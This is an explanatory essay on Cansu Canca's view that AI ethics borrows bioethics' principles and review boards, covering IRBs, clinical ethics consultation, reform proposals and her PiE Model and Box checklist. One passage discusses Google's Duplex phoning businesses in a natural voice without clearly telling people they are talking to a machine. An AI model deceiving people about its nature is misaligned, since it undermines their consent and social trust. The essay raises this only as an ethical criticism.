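# Cansu Canca on what AI ethics should learn from bioethics and health ethics

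## What was Canca's work in health ethics, and how does medicine organise ethics?

Cansu Canca is a philosopher who worked in bioethics, the study of ethical questions in medicine, health policy and biomedical research. She then founded AI Ethics Lab, which advises organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). She mainly argues that AI ethics is copying how biomedical research governs itself, with a list of principles and a board that approves or blocks projects, and that this works badly even for medical research. She wants ethicists to work inside project teams instead, solving problems with developers as the problems come up. "We don't want to be the policing overseers," she told a conference on AI in medicine in October 2024, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Setting a Foundation for Responsible AI in Healthcare* (2024).

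Canca's claim concerns only part of how medicine handles ethics. Review boards judge research projects before they start, and hospital consultation services advise on the care of individual patients. Both draw on the same few principles.

### Career

Canca studied philosophy at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul and finished her doctorate at the National University of Singapore in 2012, with a thesis on the ethics of buying and selling organs from living people. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Cansu Canca*, a profile from her time as a visiting scholar at that Harvard Law School centre in 2012 and 2013, also lists visiting research posts at Osaka University's medical ethics department and Harvard's Program in Ethics and Health, and an internship at the World Health Organization. While at the centre she was a project coordinator for the Fogarty International Research Ethics Initiative in Turkey and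 Central Asia. (Fogarty is the arm of the US National Institutes of Health that funds health research and training abroad.)

By 2015 Canca was teaching medical ethics as a full-time faculty member at the University of Hong Kong's medical school. AI Ethics Lab, which she still directs, became active in 2017 by its own account and developed a method called the PiE Model, short for "puzzle-solving in ethics". She also leads the responsible AI work at Northeastern University's Institute for Experiential AI and is a research professor in the university's philosophy department.

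According to Northeastern University, Canca spent more than a decade of her earlier career in "population-level bioethics", working on topics such as resource allocation and research on human subjects. CERN's speaker profile, *Canca, Cansu*, also lists end-of-life decisions. Population-level bioethics covers questions about policies and institutions, such as who should get a scarce treatment or what protection research subjects should have. Her published biographies list research, teaching and project posts, but no post as a hospital ethics consultant. She has stayed involved in research ethics since moving to technology, and the CITI Program's *Cansu Canca, PhD* lists her as a contributor to its training course on AI and the protection of human subjects.

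### What she argued as a bioethicist

In much of her early writing, Canca examines how rules affect the people they should protect. In her Hong Kong talk *In Defense of a Market in Kidneys*, Canca (2015) argued that governments should permit a regulated market in kidneys from living sellers. She began with the shortage in the United States, where about 101,000 people were waiting for a kidney. Surgeons there performed only 17,107 kidney transplants in 2014, and 8,094 waiting patients died or became too sick for the operation that year. A patient with a kidney from a living donor had an 87 per cent chance of surviving five years, compared with 40 per cent for a patient on haemodialysis. The donor's risk of dying within three months of surgery was 0.031 per cent, or about one in 3,200.

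She called the existing black market immoral because of its fraud, harm and malpractice. Under her proposal, sellers would give informed consent and receive standard medical care and legal protection. A single buyer might purchase all the kidneys and distribute them through the waiting list, so rich patients could not outbid poor ones.

She gave three arguments for this. The first is utilitarian. Payment would probably bring in more kidneys, shorten the wait and improve the matches, so a ban lets avoidable harm continue. The second is that a ban violates the autonomy of both the person who needs a kidney and the person who wants to sell one. The third and boldest is Kantian. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and opponents of organ sales often appeal to that rule. Canca replied that rational, informed adults who trade voluntarily respect each other's goals, and that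 the sale leaves the seller's capacity for reason intact. Kant himself, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), condemned selling a tooth for transplantation as a partial murder of oneself, so she has to accept his account of rational agency but reject his conclusion about selling body parts.

Canca argued that paying for organs would drive away few unpaid donors, because altruistic strangers supply only about 3 per cent of living donations and people who give to a relative would still have their reason to do so. She spent more effort on the objection that poverty coerces people into selling. She replied that societies let poor people take dangerous jobs in fishing, logging and the army, and that a ban on sales takes one more option from people who have few.

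She later turned that reply into a dilemma. The charge of coercion holds only if the state has a duty to meet its citizens' basic needs. If the state fulfils that duty, the ban is unnecessary because nobody sells out of desperation. If it doesn't, some offers may be coercive, but a ban constrains the poor further without restoring their autonomy.

The argument depends heavily on the quality of the regulation. Canca accepts this condition, since her conclusion assumes that regulation can reasonably secure rational, voluntary and informed participation. The figure for donor deaths comes from American donors whom hospitals had screened, so it applies to paid sellers only if they get the same care. Her position is also a minority one in policy, since by her own account every country except Iran prohibits the trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sale of Human Organs* notes that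 many people find the very idea abhorrent.

Two blog posts from her Harvard period also show her interest in how rules work in practice. Canca (2013), in *What Is (Not) Wrong With Doping*, observed that doping is cheating only while the rules forbid it, so unfairness cannot be the reason for forbidding it. She also did not think harm to athletes was enough to justify a ban, because elite sport already injures people through childhood training and violent play that nobody bans. Since so many athletes evade the ban on doping, she argued that the relevant comparison is between illegal and regulated use. She called this an empirical question and admitted that a system of health checks might not work.

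The other post, *Is Turkey's Health Systems Reform as Successful as It Sounds?* (Canca, 2013), discussed a reform that its own architects had praised in *The Lancet*. The reform required doctors and nurses to contact every pregnant woman in their area and bring her in for check-ups. Each family doctor had about 3,500 registered patients, and overstretched staff sometimes phoned a woman's husband or father, or visited her home, not knowing that she had secretly had an abortion. Canca wrote that such a breach of privacy could threaten a woman's life in a country with a long history of honour killings. She relied on press reports and complaints from Turkish doctors, and left open whether these cases were side effects of a good system or signs of a failing one.

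### The principles

In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission and asked it, among other things, to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on human subjects. The commission's answer, the Belmont Report, appeared in the government's official register in 1979 and names three:

- Respect for persons: researchers must treat people as able to decide for themselves, and must protect those who cannot fully do so. In practice this calls for informed consent.
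- Beneficence: researchers must avoid harm, and must make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as they can. This calls for a systematic weighing of risks and benefits.
- Justice: the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly. This governs the choice of subjects, and counts against using prisoners or poor patients because they are easy to recruit.

Also in 1979, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who had worked on the commission's staff, and the religious ethicist James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The book covers patient care and health policy as well as research, and sets out four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence (do not inflict harm), beneficence (do good) and justice. Its main change from Belmont is to treat avoiding harm and doing good as separate duties.

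No principle on the list outranks the others. Each must be followed unless it conflicts with another, and then the person deciding has to weigh them in the circumstances. When a patient refuses a life-saving blood transfusion, autonomy conflicts with beneficence, and for a competent adult autonomy normally prevails. Beauchamp and Childress also ask readers to specify the principles, which means narrowing "respect autonomy" into something a doctor can follow, such as a rule about what to tell a patient before surgery. Philosophers call this approach principlism.

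### Institutional review boards

An institutional review board, or IRB, is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Outside the United States, it is usually called a research ethics committee. In *A New Model For AI Ethics In R&D*, Canca (2019) describes these boards as a reaction to the "horrors arising from biomedical research during World War II" and to abuses that continued into the 1970s. Canca objects that nobody put checks on the boards' power.

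In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 of 23 defendants, most of them doctors, of crimes that included lethal experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Their judgment listed ten conditions for a permissible experiment, starting with the subject's voluntary consent. This list, the Nuremberg Code, relied on experimenters to make sure they met the conditions.

Scandals followed in American research too. In 1966 the Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 ethically doubtful studies in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one, doctors had injected live cancer cells into hospital patients without telling them what the injections contained. That year the US Public Health Service began to require committee review of the research it funded. Yet since 1932 the service itself had been following about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, deceiving them about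 their condition and withholding penicillin after it became the standard cure. The Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later the law that created the Belmont commission also made review boards a legal condition of federal funding for health research.

Under the current federal regulations, known as the Common Rule, a board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board examines the research plan and the consent process. To approve a study, it must find that the researchers have minimised risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that subjects are selected fairly, and that the arrangements for consent and privacy are adequate.

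The board can approve a study, require changes to it or reject it, and can later suspend it if it causes unexpected serious harm. The head of a hospital or university can stop a study the board has approved, but cannot allow one it has rejected.

That power is limited in scope. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, separate regulations cover trials of drugs and medical devices, and many low-risk studies are exempt. Under the rule, boards consider risks to the people in the study and should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy.

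### Clinical ethics consultation

Clinical ethics consultation is a hospital service in which an ethicist or a small team helps staff, patients and families with a hard decision about care. It starts with a request, which may come from a doctor, nurse, social worker, patient or relative. The question is often whether to continue life support, who should speak for an unconscious patient, or how to respond to a refusal of treatment.

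The consultant reads the medical record, talks to the people involved, and tries to establish the medical facts and what the patient wants or would have wanted. Those involved often meet. The consultant then sets out which options are ethically and legally acceptable, and may recommend one.

*Key Insights and Priorities for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Honan, Heesters and colleagues, 2024) reports what Canadian healthcare ethicists said about good practice at a 2023 workshop. Participants wanted consultants to include everyone with moral standing in a case, from the family to the nursing staff, and to run meetings so that rank does not decide who gets heard. They also favoured a note in the patient's health record that both the patient and the treating clinicians can read. The paper reports the views of one workshop and does not survey what hospitals do.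 Participants knew that some hospital units rarely request a consultation, perhaps because staff have not heard of the service, resist it or think it takes too long. By contrast, researchers within an IRB's remit have to apply to it.

The advice is usually not binding because the law gives the decision to someone else. A competent patient may refuse treatment, and a surrogate, often a close relative, decides for a patient who cannot. The doctor is responsible for the treatment offered, and a court can settle a dispute when nobody else can. One exception is a 1999 Texas law that allows a hospital to stop life-sustaining treatment against the family's wishes if an ethics committee agrees with the doctor that the treatment is inappropriate and no other hospital accepts the patient within a set period.

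### A consultation and a review on the same ward

Suppose a 78-year-old man has had a severe stroke and cannot speak or swallow. He left no written instructions. His daughter wants the doctors to insert a feeding tube. His son objects because their father watched his own brother live on one for years and swore he would never accept one himself. A nurse, uneasy about the quarrel, calls the hospital's ethicist.

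The ethicist asks the neurologist how likely the man is to recover, hears the son and daughter separately, and then brings them together with the staff. She turns the discussion from what each of them wants to what their father would choose. She recommends tube feeding for three weeks, with a fixed date for deciding whether to continue, and writes her reasons in the record. The family and the neurologist can still choose differently.

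Suppose the neurologist now wants to test a new drug on stroke patients who cannot consent. He must send his plan to the IRB before he enrols anyone, whether or not anyone has raised a concern. The board members may never meet a patient. They ask whether he could answer the same question with patients who can consent, how relatives can make a sound decision in the short time before the drug stops being useful, and who will watch for bleeding. Then they return the plan and require a plainer consent form and an independent safety monitor. The neurologist may think the monitor is a waste of money, but he cannot give anyone the drug until he makes the changes and the board approves them.

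## Why does Canca argue against copying medical research review for AI?

In *A New Model For AI Ethics In R&D*, published in *Forbes* on 27 March 2019, Canca described scandals including racially biased facial recognition and hiring software that marked women down. Technology companies, universities and professional societies were responding with lists of principles and ethics boards, as biomedical research had done after its own scandals decades earlier. Canca calls the result the oversight and compliance model, or "ethics policing". She suspects that medicine kept it because nobody offered an alternative.

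### The borrowed principles

Her main example is AI4People, a European expert group whose scientific committee was led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In 2018 the group condensed 47 principles that other bodies had proposed for AI into five. Four were the principles of medical ethics. The fifth, explicability, requires that people be able to understand how an AI system works and hold someone responsible for it. The European Commission's expert group on AI then based its draft guidelines on this list.

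Canca argues that explicability is only a means of realising the other four principles. Canca (2020) acknowledges in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles* that AI4People held a similar view and called explicability an "enabling" principle. So there is little dispute that the list consists of four principles from medical ethics plus explicability.

The *Forbes* article credits the four principles to the Belmont Report, but the set of four comes from Beauchamp and Childress's textbook. Canca separates the two sources in a note to her 2020 article and says that their content overlaps. The error barely weakens her argument, but the difference between the sources matters for a claim about copying. The textbook's principles aren't tied to a review committee, so a company can adopt them without setting up anything like an IRB.

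### Principles that conflict

Canca objects that the principles identify the important concerns but don't settle conflicts between them. Suppose a team needs large sets of personal data to develop an AI diagnostic tool that could save lives. Respect for autonomy requires the team to ask people for consent, but beneficence requires it to finish quickly because patients are suffering, even if that means going without consent. Neither principle outranks the other, so a board that relies only on the principles cannot decide.

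In her 2020 article, which she wrote in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, Canca made the case harder by having the tool diagnose a dangerous and highly contagious disease. The team cannot fully anonymise the data, so the easy solution is unavailable. Asking for proper consent would delay the project and lead to more infections, including among people whose data the team never uses. Canca concludes that the team needs ethics experts who can apply full ethical theories, because a theory gives guidance on what to decide, not just a list of things to consider. She cites a 1990 critique by the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who argued that no theory connects the principles to one another.

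Review boards, however, have rules as well as principles. The American regulations allow a board to waive consent if the study poses minimal risk, if the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without identifiable data, and if the waiver does not harm people's rights and welfare. The researchers must also inform people afterwards when appropriate. For the contagious-disease tool, a board would ask how securely the team will hold the records and whether it could realistically contact the patients. The board would still have to judge whether a few weeks' delay makes consent impracticable, but that is a much narrower question than whether autonomy outranks beneficence. Canca's objection is therefore strongest against an organisation that has the list of principles but no such rules.

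Ethical theories conflict as well. A utilitarian would count the infections and probably use the data, while a Kantian might refuse to use patients in this way without asking them. Canca accepts that expert analysis can end with several equally permissible options. In that case, she writes, the organisation should follow its own priorities, such as individual autonomy or reducing harm, which leaves the hardest cases to the company building the tool.

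### Boards that block

Canca also objects to the boards themselves, which work at a distance from researchers and act as "all-powerful decision-makers". Their decisions typically cannot be appealed or checked by another authority. She writes that this arrangement implies that researchers cannot be trusted, and that it focuses on stopping bad projects when it could be improving good ones.

Canca is largely right about appeals in the United States, where no higher body can overturn a board's rejection. But the board must give its reasons and let the researcher respond. In the United Kingdom, researchers can appeal a health service committee's rejection and have a second committee consider the plan.

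Canca also mentions "massive practical problems" with the boards but gives no examples in the article. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 board panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 per cent of cases. Half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, and 21 per cent of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not discuss ways to reduce it. These findings support her view that the model works badly even in medicine, but they point to a different fault, which is that the panels focused on paperwork and often overlooked substantive issues.

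The boards that technology companies were setting up in 2019 had the opposite problem from the one Canca describes. Google's outside advisory council on AI, for example, had no power to block anything. Google announced the council the day before her article appeared and dissolved it nine days after the announcement, when employees protested against one of the members.

Her point about timing has held up better. She writes that most ethical problems in AI are everyday ones that a team has to solve under time pressure while developing a product. A board that reads a plan once, before work starts, will miss many of them.

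In November 2019 Canca gave a talk titled "IRBs for AI: An Unintelligent Choice" at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. She has also taught people who run IRBs. AI Ethics Lab says her May 2020 webinar for the CITI Program covered the current protections for human subjects in AI research and their limitations. In 2021 she spoke about research involving AI to the US Department of Health and Human Services and at the annual conference of PRIM&R, an American association for people who work in research protection. This work is consistent with the *Forbes* article, where she says AI ethics needs "more than merely establishing an ethics board" but does not call for abolishing medicine's existing boards.

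### What medicine has and AI development lacks

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt also doubts that medicine's principles will work for AI, but for a different reason. Canca thinks the model was faulty to begin with. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that principles have had real influence in medicine because other institutions support them, and that AI development lacks four of these supports:

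- Common aims: doctors and patients both want the patient to be well, and professional codes and regulation require doctors to promote the patient's interests. Developers in private companies have no such duty to the people their systems affect, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders.
- Professional norms: medicine has spent centuries working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association first published its code in 1847 and has revised it into a highly detailed document. AI developers come from many disciplines, and the codes of their professional bodies are short and theoretical.
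- Tested methods: hospitals, professional societies and review committees turn medical principles into policies and precedents. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities.
- Accountability: patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. Most software engineers need no licence, so expulsion from a professional body does not stop them working.

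Mittelstadt's contrast in aims holds better for treatment than for research. A doctor running a drug trial also wants results and publications, and sometimes has money at stake, so the doctor's interests can conflict with the patient's. Review boards exist partly because of that conflict. If the conflict is larger in a company that sells AI, Mittelstadt's comparison is a reason to have boards there too.

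He agrees with Canca that no accepted ranking of principles exists and that ethics should be a continuing process. He also wants more ethical work on real cases inside companies. But he is much less willing to rely on a company's goodwill. He warns that an ethicist on the development team costs money and that companies may discard ethical considerations that conflict with commercial incentives. He cites a meta-analysis which found that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation builds the code into its culture and actively enforces it.

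Mittelstadt therefore calls for binding accountability, independent audits and possibly licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. The evidence on codes supports Canca's doubts about lists of principles, but Mittelstadt's case for enforcement is awkward for her because enforcement is close to what she calls policing.

### Proposals to repair the boards

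Several groups share some of Canca's complaints but would rather reform the boards than create alternatives to them. In *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021), Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues examined how IRBs cope with AI in universities and companies and recommended ways to adapt them. They want board members to have clear authority over approval and to make decisions transparently, according to Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*. Friesen told the outlet that this matters especially for the new boards in technology companies, many of which are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view". Friesen's worry that boards have too little power doesn't contradict Canca's that they have too much, since Friesen's description fits company boards and Canca's fits university and hospital boards.

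The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) notes that AI projects often escape ethics review because they use public data or do not directly involve human subjects. It draws on workshops with 42 members of AI and data science research institutions and interviews with eight experts. Other projects passed review but later caused an outcry, including image-recognition research that claimed to identify homosexuality or criminality from pictures. The institute recommends reviewing high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect the data and again before they publish.

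Stanford University took a different approach by making its AI grants conditional on completing an ethics review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe this Ethics and Society Review in *ESR* (2021). Applicants must write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel drawn from across the campus responds to the statement, sometimes over several rounds. In its first year the panel handled 41 proposals. Among researchers who answered a survey afterwards, 58 per cent said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

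These are the researchers' own reports, and they do not show whether the projects became less harmful. Still, the scheme addresses part of Canca's argument, because it combines a compulsory check with a conversation that can improve the work. It also covers harm to society, which American IRBs mostly leave out. Its leverage comes from the grant, so it would not reach a company that pays for its own research.

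The University of Oxford has chosen to adapt its existing committees. In *Ethics Review of AI research*, Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) report on a half-day workshop in March 2024 that brought together AI researchers and members of the university's ethics committees. Participants broadly agreed that the established principles and review structures still provide a good basis for AI research. Their main worry was speed, since the best AI technique for a study can change between approval and the start of work. Some also feared that committees would treat every project that used AI as high-risk, whether the AI diagnosed patients or helped turn research findings into art.

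They recommended criteria for high-risk and low-risk AI research, a specialist panel to advise the committees, training for members, and a register of AI studies. They also wanted the university to try a "rolling review" of projects likely to change a lot along the way. Oxford is setting up the panel and the register, and is monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. The university's central ethics committee helped to organise the workshop, so it was unlikely to produce a proposal to do without committees.

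The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (July 2026) goes further, concluding that the way committees operate is "not well suited" to AI research. Committees review projects before many of the risks appear, and they often lack the resources to check again while a study is running, as they are supposed to. When a study covers several countries, their demands can contradict each other. Private companies might not submit their research for review at all.

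WHO nevertheless calls committee review "indispensable" and wants to strengthen it and share the work more widely. It suggests:

- more money and training for committees, and members who understand the ethics of AI;
- specialist national or regional committees in places with little AI health research;
- assessments from researchers of the project's risks, its data and its effects on society;
- "ethics by design", which means that researchers look for problems such as bias from the start;
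- funding conditions that make researchers identify risks and complete ethics training.

WHO also suggests that ethicists could join multidisciplinary research teams, which is close to Canca's proposal. It warns that simply widening the committees' remit could overwhelm them, so it assigns some of the oversight to funders, journals, regulators and the bodies that control access to health data.

Aucouturier and Grinbaum (2025), in *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics*, suggest combining the two approaches by putting AI ethics professionals on the committee and having them stay in touch with the project team as the work goes on. The team would get the continuing help that Canca wants, from someone whose position does not depend on the project. This would take a lot of time from committees whose members are often unpaid.

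### Independence from those who profit

The best argument for a review board is that its members can be people who gain nothing if the project goes ahead. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic tool has a reason to judge that the risks are small and that getting consent would take too long. Its staff may sincerely believe this, which makes the bias harder for them to notice.

In an example WHO gives from American hospitals, a company that sells electronic health record systems used its own patient records to build a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and released it quickly. Outside researchers later found that the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for nearly one in five hospital patients. The company disputed the finding but later released a revised version. An ethicist on the team could have asked for an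 independent test before release, but only someone with authority over the company could have required one. An ordinary IRB might not have seen the model, because companies often develop such tools without submitting them for review.

In the *Forbes* article, Canca offers only a partial reply. She says that fixing problems early saves resources and can prevent scandals, so a company has its own reasons to listen to its ethicists. Those reasons apply when the harm is likely to hurt the company too, but they are weaker when the people harmed never learn that an algorithm was involved. She also complains that the public knows little about how technology companies use their principles. But she does not say what an ethicist should do if the company ignores the advice, and she does not propose giving the ethicist power to stop a project or protection against dismissal.

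This gap is serious because, as WHO notes, many large technology companies have disbanded their AI ethics teams or made them a lower priority in recent years. Outside consultants depend on their clients for work too. In *What do Corporations need to Ethically Implement AI?*, Lloyd quotes Canca as saying her own team's goal "is to help industry", a term she uses to include organisations such as hospitals and law enforcement.

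Boards are not automatically independent, either. Some companies review their research internally or pay a commercial committee to do it, and WHO wants governments to check that such committees exercise independent judgement. Canca's complaint that nobody checks the boards is fair, but appeals and published decisions would address it while keeping the outside check. A company can also have both a board and an ethicist on the team. For the diagnostic tool, the ethicist could help design a workable form of consent months before a board saw the plan, and the board could still reject the plan if the company decided to skip consent to get to market sooner.

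## What does the AI Ethics Lab method keep from bioethics, and what does it change?

Canca proposes "ethics integration" as an alternative to the review board. In the second half of the *Forbes* article, she divides it into three components: training developers, analysing ethical problems inside the project, and setting company policy on recurring questions. Her running example is an AI health coach. It would continuously collect a person's health data from wearables, social media and a home assistant, ask about their values, weaknesses and goals, and advise them on how to live healthily.

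### From training to company policy

Training comes first because developers, whom Canca calls "first responders", are well placed to notice a problem early. Her Lab teaches them ethical concepts and structured argument, on the view that mathematically minded people can apply their logic to ethics too. Developers of the health coach should notice that insurers and employers would want such intimate data and might not use it in the user's interest. They should also see that a tool designed to change behaviour can manipulate people, and that training data imbalanced by gender or race could cause more errors for some groups.

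Developers are not experts in ethics, so Canca does not leave the solutions to them alone. Ethicists join the project team as employees or consultants and work with it from early research through updates to the finished product. For the coach, they would help design a form of consent that covers both sharing the data and using the advice, and work out how to balance a user's preferences against public health. They would also set limits on nudges, which steer people towards a choice without removing the others. Canca poses these questions but does not answer them, so the example shows who should work on a problem and when, but not how an analysis reaches a result.

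Canca thinks some decisions are too large for a project team, such as whether to sell the coach to aggressive businesses or oppressive governments that could use the data against users. She wants an ethics team of ethicists and people from other departments to set policy on such matters, including whether the company works with the military and whether it publishes research that others could misuse. She thinks many of these questions have more than one right answer, and that a company needs a policy partly to avoid deciding similar cases inconsistently.

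The Lab has offered this work to clients as the PiE Model since 2018. AI Ethics Lab's *The PiE Model* lists four services:

- Roadmap: the Lab assesses an organisation's ethical needs and readiness, and draws up a plan of action.
- Strategy: it creates guidelines, procedures and a governance structure for complex questions that recur.
- Analysis: it looks for the ethical puzzles in a particular product and works out solutions.
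- Training: it prepares the people who build, buy and manage AI to act as first responders.

The last three match the components in the *Forbes* article, and the roadmap adds an assessment of the client before the other work begins. The Lab prefers the word "puzzle" to "problem" because it wants teams to look for both risks and chances to do good. An IRB weighs a project's benefits against its risks, while a PiE analysis is supposed to identify ways to increase the benefits.

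The contrast with medicine is weaker for rules. AI Ethics Lab says it does not spend its time on "debates, rules, codes, and approvals", yet its strategy service produces guidelines and procedures. The difference is that the company writes them, with the Lab's help, instead of a government.

### Core and instrumental principles

By the spring of 2020, organisations had published more than 100 sets of AI principles. In *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, Canca argues that these lists are hard to use because they mix core principles with instrumental ones. Core principles protect things that are valuable for their own sake, and she recognises three: respect for autonomy, beneficence (which includes avoiding harm) and justice. Instrumental principles matter because they serve the core ones. Transparency, for example, supports autonomy and justice by letting people understand and audit systems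 that affect them. Accountability serves justice by assigning responsibility, and it prevents harm by deterring people from causing it.

The Lab sorted all the published principles under the three core ones. About 25–30 per cent concerned autonomy, 32–34 per cent beneficence and 36–41 per cent justice. Canca calls this split surprisingly balanced and says it holds across industries and regions. She attributes the larger share for justice to the breadth of the idea, which includes equal treatment, equal opportunity and protection of the worst off.

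The balance between principles depends partly on how they are sorted. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, cite an earlier review of AI guidelines in which "freedom and autonomy" came far behind transparency, justice, non-maleficence and responsibility. Canca's scheme counts much of what organisations say about transparency and privacy as a concern for autonomy, which raises autonomy's share. Some items could go under almost any heading. For example, the Lab's interactive map of principles lists explicability under autonomy, harm, benefit and justice. Counting principles also doesn't measure how much an organisation cares about them when following them costs money.

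The distinction is more useful for decisions. Canca compares two systems and asks whether each must be explainable, meaning that people can understand how it reaches its results. She considers explainability crucial for a system that estimates risk to help judges set bail, because the judge and the defendant need to engage with the estimate, and because an explanation makes errors and bias easier to find. The other system optimises energy use in a car. Drivers need to know what it does and whether it is safe, and developers need to test it rigorously, but neither autonomy nor safety requires an account of its inner workings. If explainability would reduce the system's accuracy or safety, the team should give it up. Canca treats this as a choice of tools, though a team that considered every item on its list equally basic would see a moral dilemma.

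### The Box

The Box is a checklist for making such choices. According to its manual, AI Ethics Lab's *What is the Box?*, it groups instrumental principles under the core principles they serve. Seven are under autonomy, including consent, privacy and human control. Those under beneficence include accuracy, security and well-being, and those under justice include non-discrimination and contestability. A team uses a slider to rate its technology on each instrumental principle, or marks the principle as not applicable. If a score is low, the team can improve the technology on that principle or rely on another that serves the same core principle.

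The manual works through a hiring algorithm for a technology firm whose leaders have always been mostly men. The developers train it on the firm's past hiring decisions and hide each applicant's gender. Human staff read only the CVs that score above a threshold. The Lab gives the system low marks for transparency, explainability and human control, because neither applicants nor staff can see how it works. It also gives low marks for justice, since the historical data are probably biased against women and hiding gender is unlikely to fix that. Applicants also have no way to appeal. But the sliders only record a judgement that someone has already made, so developers who believed that hiding gender had solved the problem could give their system a high mark for non-discrimination. The Box therefore depends on the training that comes before it.

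A second case shows what the core principles add to a company's own list. *A Guide to the Dynamics of AI Principles* (Usta, Al-Qutub and colleagues, 2020), which Canca co-wrote, applies Google's AI principles to Duplex, a Google system that phones businesses and makes appointments in a natural-sounding voice. When Google's principles are sorted under the three core principles, only privacy falls under autonomy. The guide adds two other requirements of autonomy, telling people that they are talking to a machine and not deceiving them, and it adds the risk to social trust under harm.

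The guide blames Google for neglecting deception after announcing its principles, which the guide dates to March 2018. Google published them that June, a month after it demonstrated Duplex, so the case can't show a company ignoring its own principles. It does show that the principles would not have covered deception, the main complaint about Duplex.

When core principles conflict, the checklist is not enough and the team has to call in an ethics expert, as with the diagnostic tool for a contagious disease, because it cannot trade autonomy for beneficence the way it trades one safeguard for another. By the same test, the health coach's developers could compare ways of protecting privacy themselves, but they would need an ethicist to decide how hard the coach may push a user who keeps ignoring good advice.

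A completed checklist can give a false impression that a project has passed, a known weakness that Aucouturier and Grinbaum describe from their work training review committees. Canca shares this worry. In a *Q&A* with Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, she criticises organisations that look for a list of requirements to comply with before getting on with the innovation. The Box's manual likewise describes the Box as "only the start of an ethics analysis".

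### Why she builds on principles she criticises

In 2019 Canca objected that AI ethics was importing the principles of bioethics. A year later she built the Box on nearly the same principles, merging non-maleficence with beneficence as the Belmont Report did. The Lab's guide states that its three core principles form the principlism framework from bioethics.

The two positions are compatible if she objects to using principles as a decision procedure. Her 2020 article describes them as a list of considerations that helps people spot and understand a problem. Annoni (2026), in *Principlism, common morality and the normative independence of biomedical ethics*, details the critique by Clouser and Gert that Canca cites. Clouser and Gert coined the word "principlism" as a criticism. They argued that a real principle is shorthand for a theory. Mill's principle of utility summarises utilitarianism,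 so someone unsure how to apply it can go back to the theory. In their view, the four principles of bioethics take autonomy from Kant, beneficence from Mill, justice from Rawls and non-maleficence from Gert himself, but leave out the reasoning that supported each one, so they are only chapter headings.

Canca accepts this description and builds a tool from it. If the principles are really a checklist, the tool should openly present them as one and leave conflicts between them to be resolved by other means. Clouser and Gert were more critical because they thought the principles misled people in practice as well as in theory.

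She also disagrees with them about what should happen next. Gert offered a single account of morality with a procedure for hard cases, while Canca's expert draws on several rival theories. Clouser and Gert used the term "anthology syndrome" for teaching people to pick whichever theory suits the case, and this criticism could also apply to Canca's expert. Gert would also object to the merged principle of beneficence. He held that morality forbids causing harm but usually only encourages doing good, so a heading that covers both could lead a team to offset injuries to some people with benefits to others.

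Beauchamp and Childress concede, in a passage Annoni quotes, that their principles offer little more than a classification scheme until someone interprets and specifies them. They add that nobody starts from the bare principles, because doctors already have laws, professional standards and experience of earlier cases. Beauchamp argues in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that every method requires judgement when obligations conflict. Heuser and colleagues find that even the opposing sides of the old debate agreed that something more than principles was necessary, whether a procedure or a trained capacity to judge, and Canca proposes to meet this need with a person.

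That answer leaves a difficulty, because Canca can borrow the principle "do good" for the Box but not the doctor's role that gives it content. Annoni, defending Beauchamp and Childress on this point, argues that a doctor's role brings duties to help patients that general morality does not impose on everyone. "Do good" therefore has a fairly definite meaning for a surgeon. It has a much less definite one for someone building a recommendation system, who, as Mittelstadt points out, belongs to no profession with comparable duties.

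### The ethicist on the team and the ethicist on the ward

Canca's ethicist looks much like a hospital ethics consultant, who advises on a particular case and leaves the decision to others. The comparison is this report's, and Canca does not name hospital consultation as her model in the *Forbes* article, the 2020 article or the interview with Context. The published notes for *111* (2022), an episode of the podcast AI and You about her move from medical ethics to AI, do not mention it either.

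Others do claim the link. McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022), in *Embedded ethics*, propose that ethicists work with the developers of medical AI from the planning stage onwards, and say that they are borrowing from the ethics advice services of hospitals. The two jobs compare as follows:

| | Hospital ethics consultant | Ethicist in a project team |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls | Staff, patients or relatives | The company or the head of the project |
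| When they enter | When a decision about a patient becomes difficult | Ideally at the start, before anyone has noticed a problem |
| Who decides | Usually the patient or a surrogate, among the treatments the doctor offers | The lead developer or the company's management |
| Who pays | Usually the hospital | The company |

Payment is the smallest difference, because a hospital ethicist also works for the institution whose staff she advises. The people affected are in a much weaker position in AI development. A patient's daughter can ask for a consultation, and a competent patient can refuse the treatment whatever the ethicist says. A user of the health coach cannot ask to consult the company's ethicist, and may never learn that there is one. The user can decline the product, but a job applicant cannot opt out of the hiring algorithm that rejects them.

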